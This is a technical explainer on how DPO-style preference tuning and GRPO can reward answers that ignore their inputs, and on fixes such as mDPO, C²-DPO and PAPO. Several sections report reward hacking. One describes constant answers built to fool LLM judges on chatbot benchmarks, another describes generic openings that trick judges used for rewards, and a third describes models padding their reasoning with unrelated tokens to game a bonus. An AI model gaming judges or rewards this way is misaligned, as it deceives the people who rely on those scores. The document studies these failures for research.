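# Keeping preference-tuned models dependent on their inputs

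## How preference tuning can reward answers that ignore the input

Preference tuning is a stage of training for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It comes after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. People, or other models in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Comparing two summaries, for example, takes less effort than writing a perfect one, so developers can collect many of these judgments. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones.

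The conditioning input is the material an answer normally has to depend on, such as the photograph for a caption, the document for a summary, or the question and any passage fetched by a search engine for a reply.

Preference tuning can leave a model less dependent on its input than its developers intended, because the answers being compared often contain clues to which one is better. If those clues identify the better answer in every pair, a model can do well in training without using the input. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, found this problem in models that answer questions about images, where tuning with every image removed gave a benchmark score similar to tuning with the images. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found a related pattern in the separate scoring models that many developers use. Those models'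 preferences stayed centred on the same values when the prompts were swapped.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair has three parts: a conditioning input $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). To train on such pairs, developers need a rule that connects choices to numbers. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rate players from the results of their matches. Each answer gets a score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

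$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The difference $m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the margin. A margin of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, and a margin of 3 gives the chosen answer a 95% chance.

A reward model is a network that takes an input and an answer and returns $r(x,y)$. Its training loss on one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the choice the labeller actually made:

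$$L(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The loss is 0.693 at a margin of zero. It approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so a larger margin always lowers the loss further.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older two-stage procedure, a trained reward model then guides the language model. The language model $\pi$ tries out answers, and training pushes it toward those with high reward. A penalty holds it near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference tuning:

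$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the maximization above has an exact solution:

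$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The partition function $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could give. It has far too many terms to compute, but its value depends only on the input.

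Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it drops out, and the awkward sum with it. What remains of an answer's reward is its implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which a developer can compute directly from the language model under training, $\pi_\theta$. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this quantity in place of the reward:

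$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big), \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The implicit reward is positive for an answer that tuning has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. DPO is therefore a form of reward-model training in which the language model also serves as the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation and catalogues the many variants that followed.

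Because of this cancellation, adding any function of $x$ to the reward leaves the loss unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent. The loss always compares two answers to the same input and never compares one answer under two inputs, such as a caption paired with the right photograph and with a wrong one. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Context Blindness in DPO* that nothing in the objective explicitly requires extra context in the input to alter the preference.

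### Measuring what the input contributes

Information theory has a quantity for how much an input bears on an answer. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two is the log of how much more likely the answer becomes once the input is given:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

This log-ratio is zero when the input makes no difference, positive when the input supports the answer and negative when the input counts against it. For a question $q$ about a picture $v$, the relevant version is $\log \big(p(y \mid q,v)/p(y \mid q)\big)$, which includes the question in both terms but the picture only in the numerator. Strictly, the denominator is an average over all the pictures that might have come with the question. In practice, researchers approximate it by running the model with no picture.

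Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, use this ratio to split a model's preference in two. They work with the model's plain log probabilities, leaving the reference model aside:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q,v)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q,v)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text alone}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{PMI}(v;y_w) - \mathrm{PMI}(v;y_l)}_{\text{picture}}$$

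Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the bear?" and, without a picture, gives "brown" a probability of 0.6 and "white" 0.3. A photograph of a brown bear changes these to 0.9 and 0.03. The model's total preference for "brown" over "white" is then log(0.9/0.03), or 3.40. The picture added 2.71 of that to the 0.69, or log(0.6/0.3), that was already there.

The DPO margin is $\beta$ times the change in this total since the start of tuning. Training can raise the total through the picture term or the text term, and the loss is the same either way.

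### The response-only argument

Let $g(y)$ be a score that depends only on the answer. It might reward length, a cautious tone, or the absence of objects that models often invent. Suppose the chosen answer has the higher $g$ in every training pair. If the reward is $c \cdot g(y)$ for a positive number $c$, every margin is $c\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$, which is positive and grows with $c$. The loss on every pair therefore approaches zero as $c$ increases, even though this is a response-only reward, meaning one that doesn't depend on the input.

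The argument requires that such a $g$ exists, and for real datasets it usually does. As Mao and colleagues point out, there are vastly more possible answers than examples in any dataset, so different examples typically contain different pairs of answers, and a model can widen the gap within each pair separately. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a strict version of this for DPO in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They consider pairs of answers with no input and give each answer one free parameter. If no answer occurs in more than one pair, every optimal solution has infinite margins. They wanted to explain why DPO overfits, but their proof also shows that one score per answer is enough to fit the data perfectly, without using the input.

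That a shortcut exists does not mean training will take it. The further step concerns the gradient, the signal that tells training which way to adjust the model. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how much a pair counts in training. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. The weighting is meant to concentrate training on pairs that the model still gets wrong, and in experiments without it, models could degenerate. But the factor applies to the pair as a whole, so if wording alone has already raised the margin to 6, the model learns almost nothing about the picture from that pair.

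Machine-learning theorists had described this effect years before DPO. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation and included an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs in which the dog pictures were brighter than the cat pictures. The network learned to use brightness but not whiskers or the animals' shapes, although these were also visible in the photographs. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example with points on a plane, where a slight shift that lets a network separate two classes along the horizontal axis is enough to make it ignore the vertical axis.

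Both experiments used classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and the Bradley-Terry loss is cross-entropy applied to a margin, so the same mechanism applies to preference tuning. But unlike those classifiers, a model entering preference tuning can already make some use of pictures and documents. Starvation explains why tuning might fail to strengthen that ability, but does not on its own show that tuning destroys it.

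### Two bears

For example, a preference pair might have a picture of a brown bear, a question asking for the bear's colour, the chosen answer "brown" and the rejected answer "white". One model has learned to match the colour word to the fur, while another has raised "brown" above "white" for every picture. If both reach a margin of 3, both have a loss of log(1 + e⁻³) = 0.049 and a gradient weight of 0.047, so the loss on this pair does not distinguish the two models.

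The result depends on whether the model learns to favour one response regardless of the picture faster than it learns to use the picture. We can write the reward of "brown" minus the reward of "white" as $a + b$ for a brown bear and $a - b$ for a white one, where $a$ depends only on the response and $b$ is the part that uses the picture. If both start at zero and each training step increases $a$ ten times as much as $b$, then when the margin for a brown bear reaches 3, $a$ is 2.73 and $b$ is 0.27. For a white bear, the reward of "brown" is then still 2.45 higher than the reward of "white".

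The training data can also include the mirror pair, a picture of a white bear with "white" chosen and "brown" rejected. If the margin depends only on the responses, a margin of $m$ on the first pair is a margin of $-m$ on the second. The total loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + log(1 + eᵐ), which reaches its minimum of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386 at $m = 0$.

| Scoring rule | Loss, brown bear | Loss, white bear | Total |
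|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "brown" by 3 under every picture | 0.049 | 3.049 | 3.097 |
| Has no preference | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Favours the colour in the picture by 3 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.097 |

The gradients also change. When $a$ and $b$ start at zero, the two pairs' gradients on $a$ cancel, while both pairs push $b$ upward, so the model can now improve only by using the picture.

If the colours are unbalanced, a model can still reduce its loss by favouring the more common colour regardless of the input, though this won't fit every pair. If nine bears in ten are brown, the best response-only margin is log 9, about 2.2, and the average loss per pair is 0.325, less than half the 0.693 for a balanced set. Balancing the colour words removes only the shortcut that relies on them. If the chosen answers are also longer, the model can still reduce its loss by favouring longer answers.

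### What the ideal optimum leaves open

The formula for $\pi^*$ in DPO's derivation contains $x$ in both the reference model and the reward. This seems to rule all this out if labellers judge every pair of answers under every input. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those judgments would recover the labellers' true reward up to a function of $x$, and the resulting model would depend on the input exactly as much as their judgments do. A response-only reward would fit those judgments badly, for the same reason that it fits the two bears badly.

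Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of those comparisons, often with one label per pair, and models have billions of parameters to fit them, so many different solutions reach almost the same loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls the problem underspecified because each pair involves two unknowns, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but the loss supplies only one equation. In the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyse, the optimal solutions even include models that move nearly all their probability onto answers absent from the training data. The parameter $\beta$ is meant to keep the model near its reference, but in this setting it only changes how fast training approaches the degenerate solution.

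Even when the implicit reward depends only on the response, the tuned model can still use the picture, because the reference model does. Tuning multiplies the odds of "brown" over "white" by the same factor, $e^{m/\beta}$, for every picture, so the picture shifts the odds as much as it did before. Whether that shift is still enough to change the answer depends on how large a margin $m$ training produces. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues use, a margin of 3 multiplies the odds by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. A reference model that favoured "white" by 99 to 1 on seeing a white bear would, after tuning, favour "brown" by about a hundred billion to one. A margin of 0.3 multiplies the odds by only about 20, and "white" would still be favoured by about 5 to 1.

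Ko and colleagues compared the DPO margin in real models with and without a helpful caption in the input. The difference was concentrated near zero, as it would be with a response-only reward. However, they removed only the caption and kept the image, so the caption may have added little new information. The implicit reward is also relative to the reference model, so a difference of zero means that tuning added no reliance on the caption, and the model may still use it as much as it did before.

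Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, come closer to showing an actual loss. They tuned a vision-language model on RLHF-V, a set of 5,700 pairs about images, and tracked how much more likely the chosen answers became with and without the image. The gain was larger without the image. The gain with the image minus the gain without it is the change in PMI between the image and the chosen answer, so by their figures that PMI fell during training. Their version of DPO adds an anchor, a term that directly pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, so plain DPO might behave differently.

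### An answer with no input at all

The limiting case is a program that returns the same text whatever anyone asks. Its answers have a PMI of zero with every question. In 2024 Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered such "null models" in three popular tests of chatbots, in which a language model acts as the judge. Using GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge, one constant answer per test, tuned without access to the test questions, achieved the following:

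| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues designed the text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, then improved it by automated search. When they tried ordinary persuasive text on AlpacaEval 2.0, such as a paragraph praising its own quality, it won less than 1% of the time. Their result is therefore poor evidence that judges prefer bland, generic answers. It does show that an answer can get a very high automatic score while carrying no information about the question. Developers use language models as judges to supply training rewards as well as benchmark scores.

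*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the model's answers collapsed to under 30 tokens (words or word fragments) of generic introduction, with no solution. The judge kept marking them correct, even though it had been given the correct answer for comparison. The researchers also tested ten such empty answers on other judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, the most successful empty answer fooled Llama-3-70B 80% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 about 4%.

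Retraining largely fixed this known trick. The team added 20,000 examples of empty openings, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary ones. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the test phrases and agreed with human graders about as well as before. But a broader test from the same summer, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), ran 15 kinds of attack across 13 models and found that judges could still be manipulated, though how easily varied widely with the model and the wording of its instructions.

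### Where researchers would intervene

Researchers disagree about which part of this process to repair. Some blame the loss, which has no term for a change of input, and add one. Others keep the loss and change the preference data so that wording alone no longer reveals which answer is preferred. Others work on the reward model, trying to separate the part of its score that depends only on the response from the part that depends on the input. Some leave training unchanged and adjust the model's choice of each word during generation, favouring words that the input makes more likely. In summarization, where the source document is available, one proposal is to check the summary against it during training and reward the model for agreement. Some researchers would also train the model on documents that contradict what it remembers from earlier training, so that it cannot answer correctly without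 reading them.

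## The view that the training loss is at fault

By 2024 several groups had applied DPO to models that answer questions about images. Some of the tuned models improved, but others invented objects more often than before. Researchers usually blamed the preference data, but Wang and colleagues blamed the loss, which never compares the same answer under two different images. The labellers considered the images when they judged the answers, but the loss uses only their choice of which answer was better.

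Others have since made the same diagnosis. Feng and colleagues say that DPO compares answers conditioned on an image but never compares images. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that comparing answers cannot guarantee that the model reads the image accurately, and describes a second comparison, between images, as an optional part of existing methods.

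The usual remedy keeps DPO and adds a loss term in which the input changes. A program can make the altered input, for example by cropping or masking the picture, so developers need no new labels.

### Training without the images

This view began with an experiment on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tuned it with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of answers by 12 vision-language models, then repeated the training with every image deleted. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, which uses 96 questions about photographs to test for invented content. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. The version trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly higher.

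Ordinary DPO raised the original model's score only slightly, from 2.11 to 2.28. The experiment suggests that this gain came from the text. It does not show that the tuned model ignored pictures, since both versions could still use them in the test.

Adding more pairs did not help DPO much either. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence against the data explanation, because a model trained with a loss that used the images should improve when trained on more of them. But additional pairs from the same collection may contain the same giveaway wording, so the result doesn't rule out that better pairs would help.

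Feng and colleagues compared the vision-language model LLaVA's internal representations of 200 samples, consisting of original images and copies without the key content. The representations of the two groups largely overlapped, both in the original model and after DPO. This suggests that DPO failed to correct an existing weakness rather than causing it.

### One answer under two images

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. One is an input-contrast loss, which holds the chosen answer fixed and compares its reward under the true image $v$ with its reward under an altered image $v'$:

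$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(v,q,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(v',q,y_w)\big)$$

By default, $v'$ is a random crop of the original. It should fit the answer less well than $v$ does while still resembling it.

A response-only reward cannot lower this loss. If the reward is $c \cdot g(y)$, the two terms are equal and their difference is zero, so the loss stays at 0.693 however large $c$ becomes. In the example of the brown bear photograph, a model that has raised "brown" above "white" by 3 for every picture has a DPO loss of 0.049 and an input-contrast loss of 0.693, for a total of 0.742. A model that has the same margin but also gives "brown" a reward 3 higher under the true picture than under the altered one has a total loss of 0.097.

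Written out in probabilities, the difference inside the loss is

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q,v)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q,v')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q,v')}\right)$$

If the altered image contains no useful information, the first logarithm approximates the PMI between the original image and the chosen answer, and the second approximates the same PMI before tuning. The loss therefore rewards increasing that PMI.

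Training can produce this growth by making the answer more likely under the true image or less likely under the altered one. For a short answer, nearly all of the growth has to come from lowering the answer's probability under the altered image. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward difference of 3 requires the logarithm to grow by 30, but if "brown" already has a probability of 0.9 under the true image, raising it to 1 adds only 0.11.

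The other added term is the anchor, which acts on the chosen answer under the true image:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(v,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

Both DPO and the input-contrast loss depend only on differences, so the chosen answer can become less likely as long as whatever it is compared with falls further. Wang and colleagues often saw this happen during DPO. They set $\delta$ to zero, which makes the anchor loss 0.693 when the answer's probability has not changed since the start of tuning. A reward of −1 raises the loss to 1.313, and a reward of +1 lowers it to 0.313. The anchor therefore always pushes the answer's probability up, but does not guarantee that it stays above its starting value. mDPO adds the three losses with equal weight.

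Later versions vary the recipe. Feng and colleagues use the average log probability per token in place of the implicit reward, so they need no reference model. They also replace the logarithmic loss with one that falls to zero once the difference between the two images reaches a target $\gamma$:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \gamma - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid q,v) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid q,v')}{|y_w|}\Big)$$

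Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Unlike mDPO's loss, this one does not fall further as the difference grows past the target.

If the altered picture shows something definite, such as a white bear, and the rejected answer is correct for that picture, a developer can also train the model to give the rejected answer a higher reward under the altered picture than under the original. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes this symmetrical loss, but objects that the partition function no longer cancels when the two inputs differ.

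### What mDPO improved

Wang and colleagues tested mDPO on Bunny and the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using the same 10,000 pairs they used for DPO. Besides MMHalBench, they used two tests of image description. Object HalBench measures how many descriptions mention an object not in the picture. AMBER uses another 1,000 images to measure hallucination and coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.

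| Model | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with invented objects | AMBER, descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

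The clearest improvement was on questions with a false premise, such as one that asks about something the photograph doesn't show. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before tuning, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. Models tuned with DPO often accepted the premise and answered accordingly, while the mDPO version could use the picture to reject it. However, a general habit of disputing questions would also raise this score, and the category accounts for about half of Bunny's overall gain over DPO despite containing only 12 questions. On questions about the attributes of objects, Bunny's score fell from 3.92 before tuning to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO.

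Domain experts also compared the answers of the two tuned versions of Bunny on MMHalBench. They judged mDPO's answer at least as good as DPO's in 89% of cases.

The drop in coverage complicates the result, because a model can also reduce hallucination by leaving out low-confidence objects, without any improvement in how it processes the image. Bunny's descriptions mentioned 67.4% of the objects present, compared with 74.1% under DPO. Wang and colleagues call this drop minor next to the reduction in hallucination, which is reasonable given the numbers. LLaVA's coverage fell by less and stayed slightly above its level before tuning.

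They also note that Bunny with mDPO scored 2.96, close to the 3.01 of Qwen-VL-Chat, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model that had received ordinary DPO on all 80,000 Silkie pairs. The two started from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, but it suggests that the loss can matter as much as a larger dataset.

### Comparing margins instead of answers

mDPO rewards the chosen answer for becoming more likely under the true input. It places no such condition on the rejected answer. If a picture of a kitchen raises the reward of both a good and a bad description by 2, the input-contrast loss falls, although the picture has done nothing to separate them.

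Ko and colleagues address this by comparing margins. Their method is called C²-DPO, for context-calibrated DPO, and is unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name. They define contextual preference gain as the margin under the full input $x$ minus the margin under a degraded input $x'$:

$$\mathrm{CPG}(x,x') = \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big) - \big(\hat r_\theta(x',y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x',y_l)\big)$$

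In the kitchen example the gain is zero, as it should be. The partition functions also cancel, as they do in DPO.

In their main experiments, $x$ contains a picture, a question and a caption without hallucinations, while $x'$ lacks the caption. Ko and colleagues show that the gain then equals

$$\beta\,\Big(\Delta\mathrm{PMI}_\theta - \Delta\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{ref}}\Big), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{PMI} = \mathrm{PMI}(c;y_w) - \mathrm{PMI}(c;y_l)$$

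where $c$ is the caption and both PMIs take the picture and question as given. The gain therefore measures how much tuning has increased the caption's contribution to the preference. It corresponds to the picture term in Feng and colleagues' split, with the caption in place of the picture and the starting value subtracted.

The gain is the difference the researchers found to be near zero after tuning Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO. It was also near zero on the same 2,000 training examples for two revisions of DPO: SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages the log probability over the length of the answer, and RDPO, which adjusts the reward for length. Both revisions were meant to fix other faults in DPO. The researchers also report that models with a higher gain hallucinate less.

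The C²-DPO loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x) + \lambda_c \log\big(1 + e^{-\mathrm{CPG}(x,x')}\big) + \lambda_u\, L_{\text{DPO}}(x')$$

The first term is ordinary DPO with the full input. The middle term falls as the gain rises, and stays at 0.693 if the reward depends only on the response. The last term applies DPO to the degraded input. Without it, a model could increase the gain by getting worse when the caption is missing. Suppose both margins start at 1. Raising the full margin to 3 gives a gain of 2, but so does lowering the degraded margin to −1. The last term penalizes the second change, rising from 0.313 to 1.313 before weighting. Ko and colleagues set the two weights between 0.3 and 0.5.

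### How much C²-DPO adds

The main baseline is C-DPO, which trains with ordinary DPO but includes the captions in the input. Ko and colleagues also trained on the same pairs without captions, which separates the effect of the extra information from that of the new loss. Lower numbers are better on both tests.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER | LLaVA-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-7B, AMBER |
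|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 35.5 | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 6.0 | 39.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| C-DPO | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| C²-DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 13.8 |

Adding captions made a larger difference than changing the loss. On LLaVA, for example, captions cut the Object HalBench figure from 27.4 to 5.9, and the new loss lowered it further, to 4.8. This counts against the view that the loss is the main problem, since ordinary DPO improved a great deal with better inputs.

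The fall from 2.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-VL-2B is a 36% relative reduction, but a small absolute one. On a version of the test with 300 descriptions, the size Wang and colleagues used, it would amount to about three descriptions. The paper also claims a 60% reduction in the share of mentioned objects that are invented, but that share fell from 1.6 to 1.0, a reduction of 38%.

Training with damaged captions provides stronger evidence. When the researchers masked captions with a probability of one half, the Object HalBench figure was 13.0 for C-DPO and 8.4 for C²-DPO. Adding the new terms to other methods also helped, lowering the figure from 3.9 to 3.3 for SimPO and from 3.4 to 1.7 for RDPO. Scores on general tests of science questions, reading text in images and mixed visual tasks stayed about the same.

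Ko and colleagues also tried the method on a text-only model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The full input was the question, and the degraded input was empty. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 24.1% to 25.9% for DPO and from 33.5% to 34.1% for SimPO. These gains are only suggestive, because the benchmark has 805 questions and a win rate near 25% therefore has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. The win rate also reflects the general quality of the answers and does not directly measure their dependence on the question.

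In the text-only version, the third part of the loss removes the question and trains the model to prefer the chosen answer anyway. This is a response-only preference, which the method is supposed to counter. The middle term rewards the model for strengthening this preference when the question is included. C²-DPO is thus meant to build dependence on the question on top of a general preference for certain answers, which it does not remove.

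### The same gap in reinforcement learning

Models that write out their reasoning often learn from a different signal. A developer collects questions with short, known answers, and a program gives the model's final answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

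This method has no preference pairs but has a similar gap. A model that works out the correct angle from a diagram gets the same reward as one that guesses the same angle from the wording of the question.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Without Engagement*, found signs that this matters in practice. They asked 17 models which earlier events in a video had caused the last one, then replaced the video with white frames and offered "none of them" as the correct choice. Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its original answer on 52.5% of the questions it had answered fully correctly with the real video, and its reasoning version did so on 79.3%. For GPT-5.1 and its reasoning version, the figures were 43.4% and 75.2% respectively. The reasoning versions may differ in other ways too, but Liang and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO themselves.

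The main proposal for closing the gap is perception-aware policy optimization, or PAPO. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) began by examining 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They reviewed the answers by hand and attributed 67% to misreading the picture, such as attaching the label $x$ to the wrong side of a triangle. The reasoning that followed the misreading was often sound.

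PAPO takes an answer $o$ that the model has just written and calculates its probability twice, once with the original image $I$ and once with a copy in which about 60% of the small square patches are blacked out. The ratio of the two is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the picture made little difference. Training maximizes the usual GRPO objective plus a bonus for the difference between the two distributions:

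$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\big)$$

The model rescores its first answer against the masked image instead of writing a second one, so the added training time is moderate. A training step took 19% longer for the 3-billion-parameter model and 42% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Across its benchmarks, PAPO improved accuracy by an average of 4.4% to 17.5% relative to the same training without the bonus. The upper figure is misleading because the baseline run behind it had collapsed. That comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model. PAPO scored 63.2% and the collapsed baseline scored 55.0%. When Wang, Guo and colleagues stabilized the baseline with an extra term, it reached 62.3%, which reduces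 PAPO's gain to 0.9 percentage points.

With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58.8% to 61.7%. About three fifths of the gain came from one test of counting objects, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Counting depends on the picture, so this fits the intended explanation, but the gain was uneven across tests.

The researchers also followed up 60 cases in which the GRPO model had misread the picture. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, while 24% remained perception errors and 25% became errors of another kind. The bonus did not seem to make models rely on irrelevant pictures. On text questions accompanied by an image of random noise, PAPO's accuracy was 1.4 points higher than GRPO's for the smaller model and 0.2 points lower for the larger one.

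### How a model can game the bonus

The bonus measures whether the image changed the probabilities, not whether the model understood the image. PAPO estimates the difference as $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, which is 0 when the ratio $\rho$ is 1, 0.31 when it is 2, and 6.7 when it is 10. It is also positive when the image makes the text less likely, such as 0.19 at a ratio of one half. The estimate has no upper limit and doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

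This bonus is small for fluent text, because many of the words are predictable with or without the picture. It can be larger for strange text, since the probabilities of unlikely tokens can change a lot when the image changes. Wang, Guo and colleagues saw models exploit this. With $\gamma$ set to 0.02, a 7-billion-parameter model began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. When GPT-4.1-mini graded how well answers related to the question, this model scored about 18% lower than an ordinary GRPO model. Its bonus also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

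The 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at a weight of 0.04 but not at 0.02. At 0.04, its average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 47.9% with plain GRPO. Larger models, higher weights and fully blacked-out images all made collapse more likely or made it happen sooner.

Before a collapse, the model's predictions became more random under both the original and the masked image. The team therefore added a penalty on randomness, or entropy, under both images. This prevented the collapse at a weight of 0.02 and gave the best accuracy of the four remedies they tried. Strengthening the pull toward the reference model also prevented the collapse, as did penalizing entropy under the original image alone. Penalizing it under the masked image alone only delayed the collapse. At a weight of 0.04, even penalizing entropy under both images did not prevent the collapse.

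Ko and colleagues warn that maximizing the information an input carries about the answer would encourage dependence regardless of the answer's quality, so C²-DPO's loss instead widens the difference between a good answer and a bad one. PAPO's bonus, by contrast, applies to every token of every answer the model tries, right or wrong. Only PAPO's separate reward for correctness favours useful dependence over other kinds.

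Liang and colleagues' method for video treats the model's predictions from a corrupted video as fixed while it calculates each update, and pushes only the predictions from the real video away from them. This removes the direct incentive to make the model worse on corrupted input. The real-video predictions can still move in an unhelpful direction, so the method also needs the reward for correct answers.

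### Altering attention instead of the image

Masking random patches is a crude test, because it may hide a blank wall and leave the relevant part of a diagram visible. *CFPO* (counterfactual policy optimization; Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the change inside the model.

Their method works on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of its input. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the other tokens, then uses the weights to average vectors called values. CFPO finds the places where words in the question give unusually high weight to parts of the image, defined as more than two standard deviations above the mean. At those places it replaces the image's values with the average over the whole image:

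$$Z_{\text{cf}} = A_{\text{low}} V + A_{\text{high}} \bar V$$

Here $A_{\text{low}}$ and $A_{\text{high}}$ are the ordinary and unusually high attention weights, and $V$ and $\bar V$ contain the original and average values. The altered model still receives a picture, but without the details it had attended to most. As in PAPO, training adds a bonus for the difference between the normal and altered predictions.

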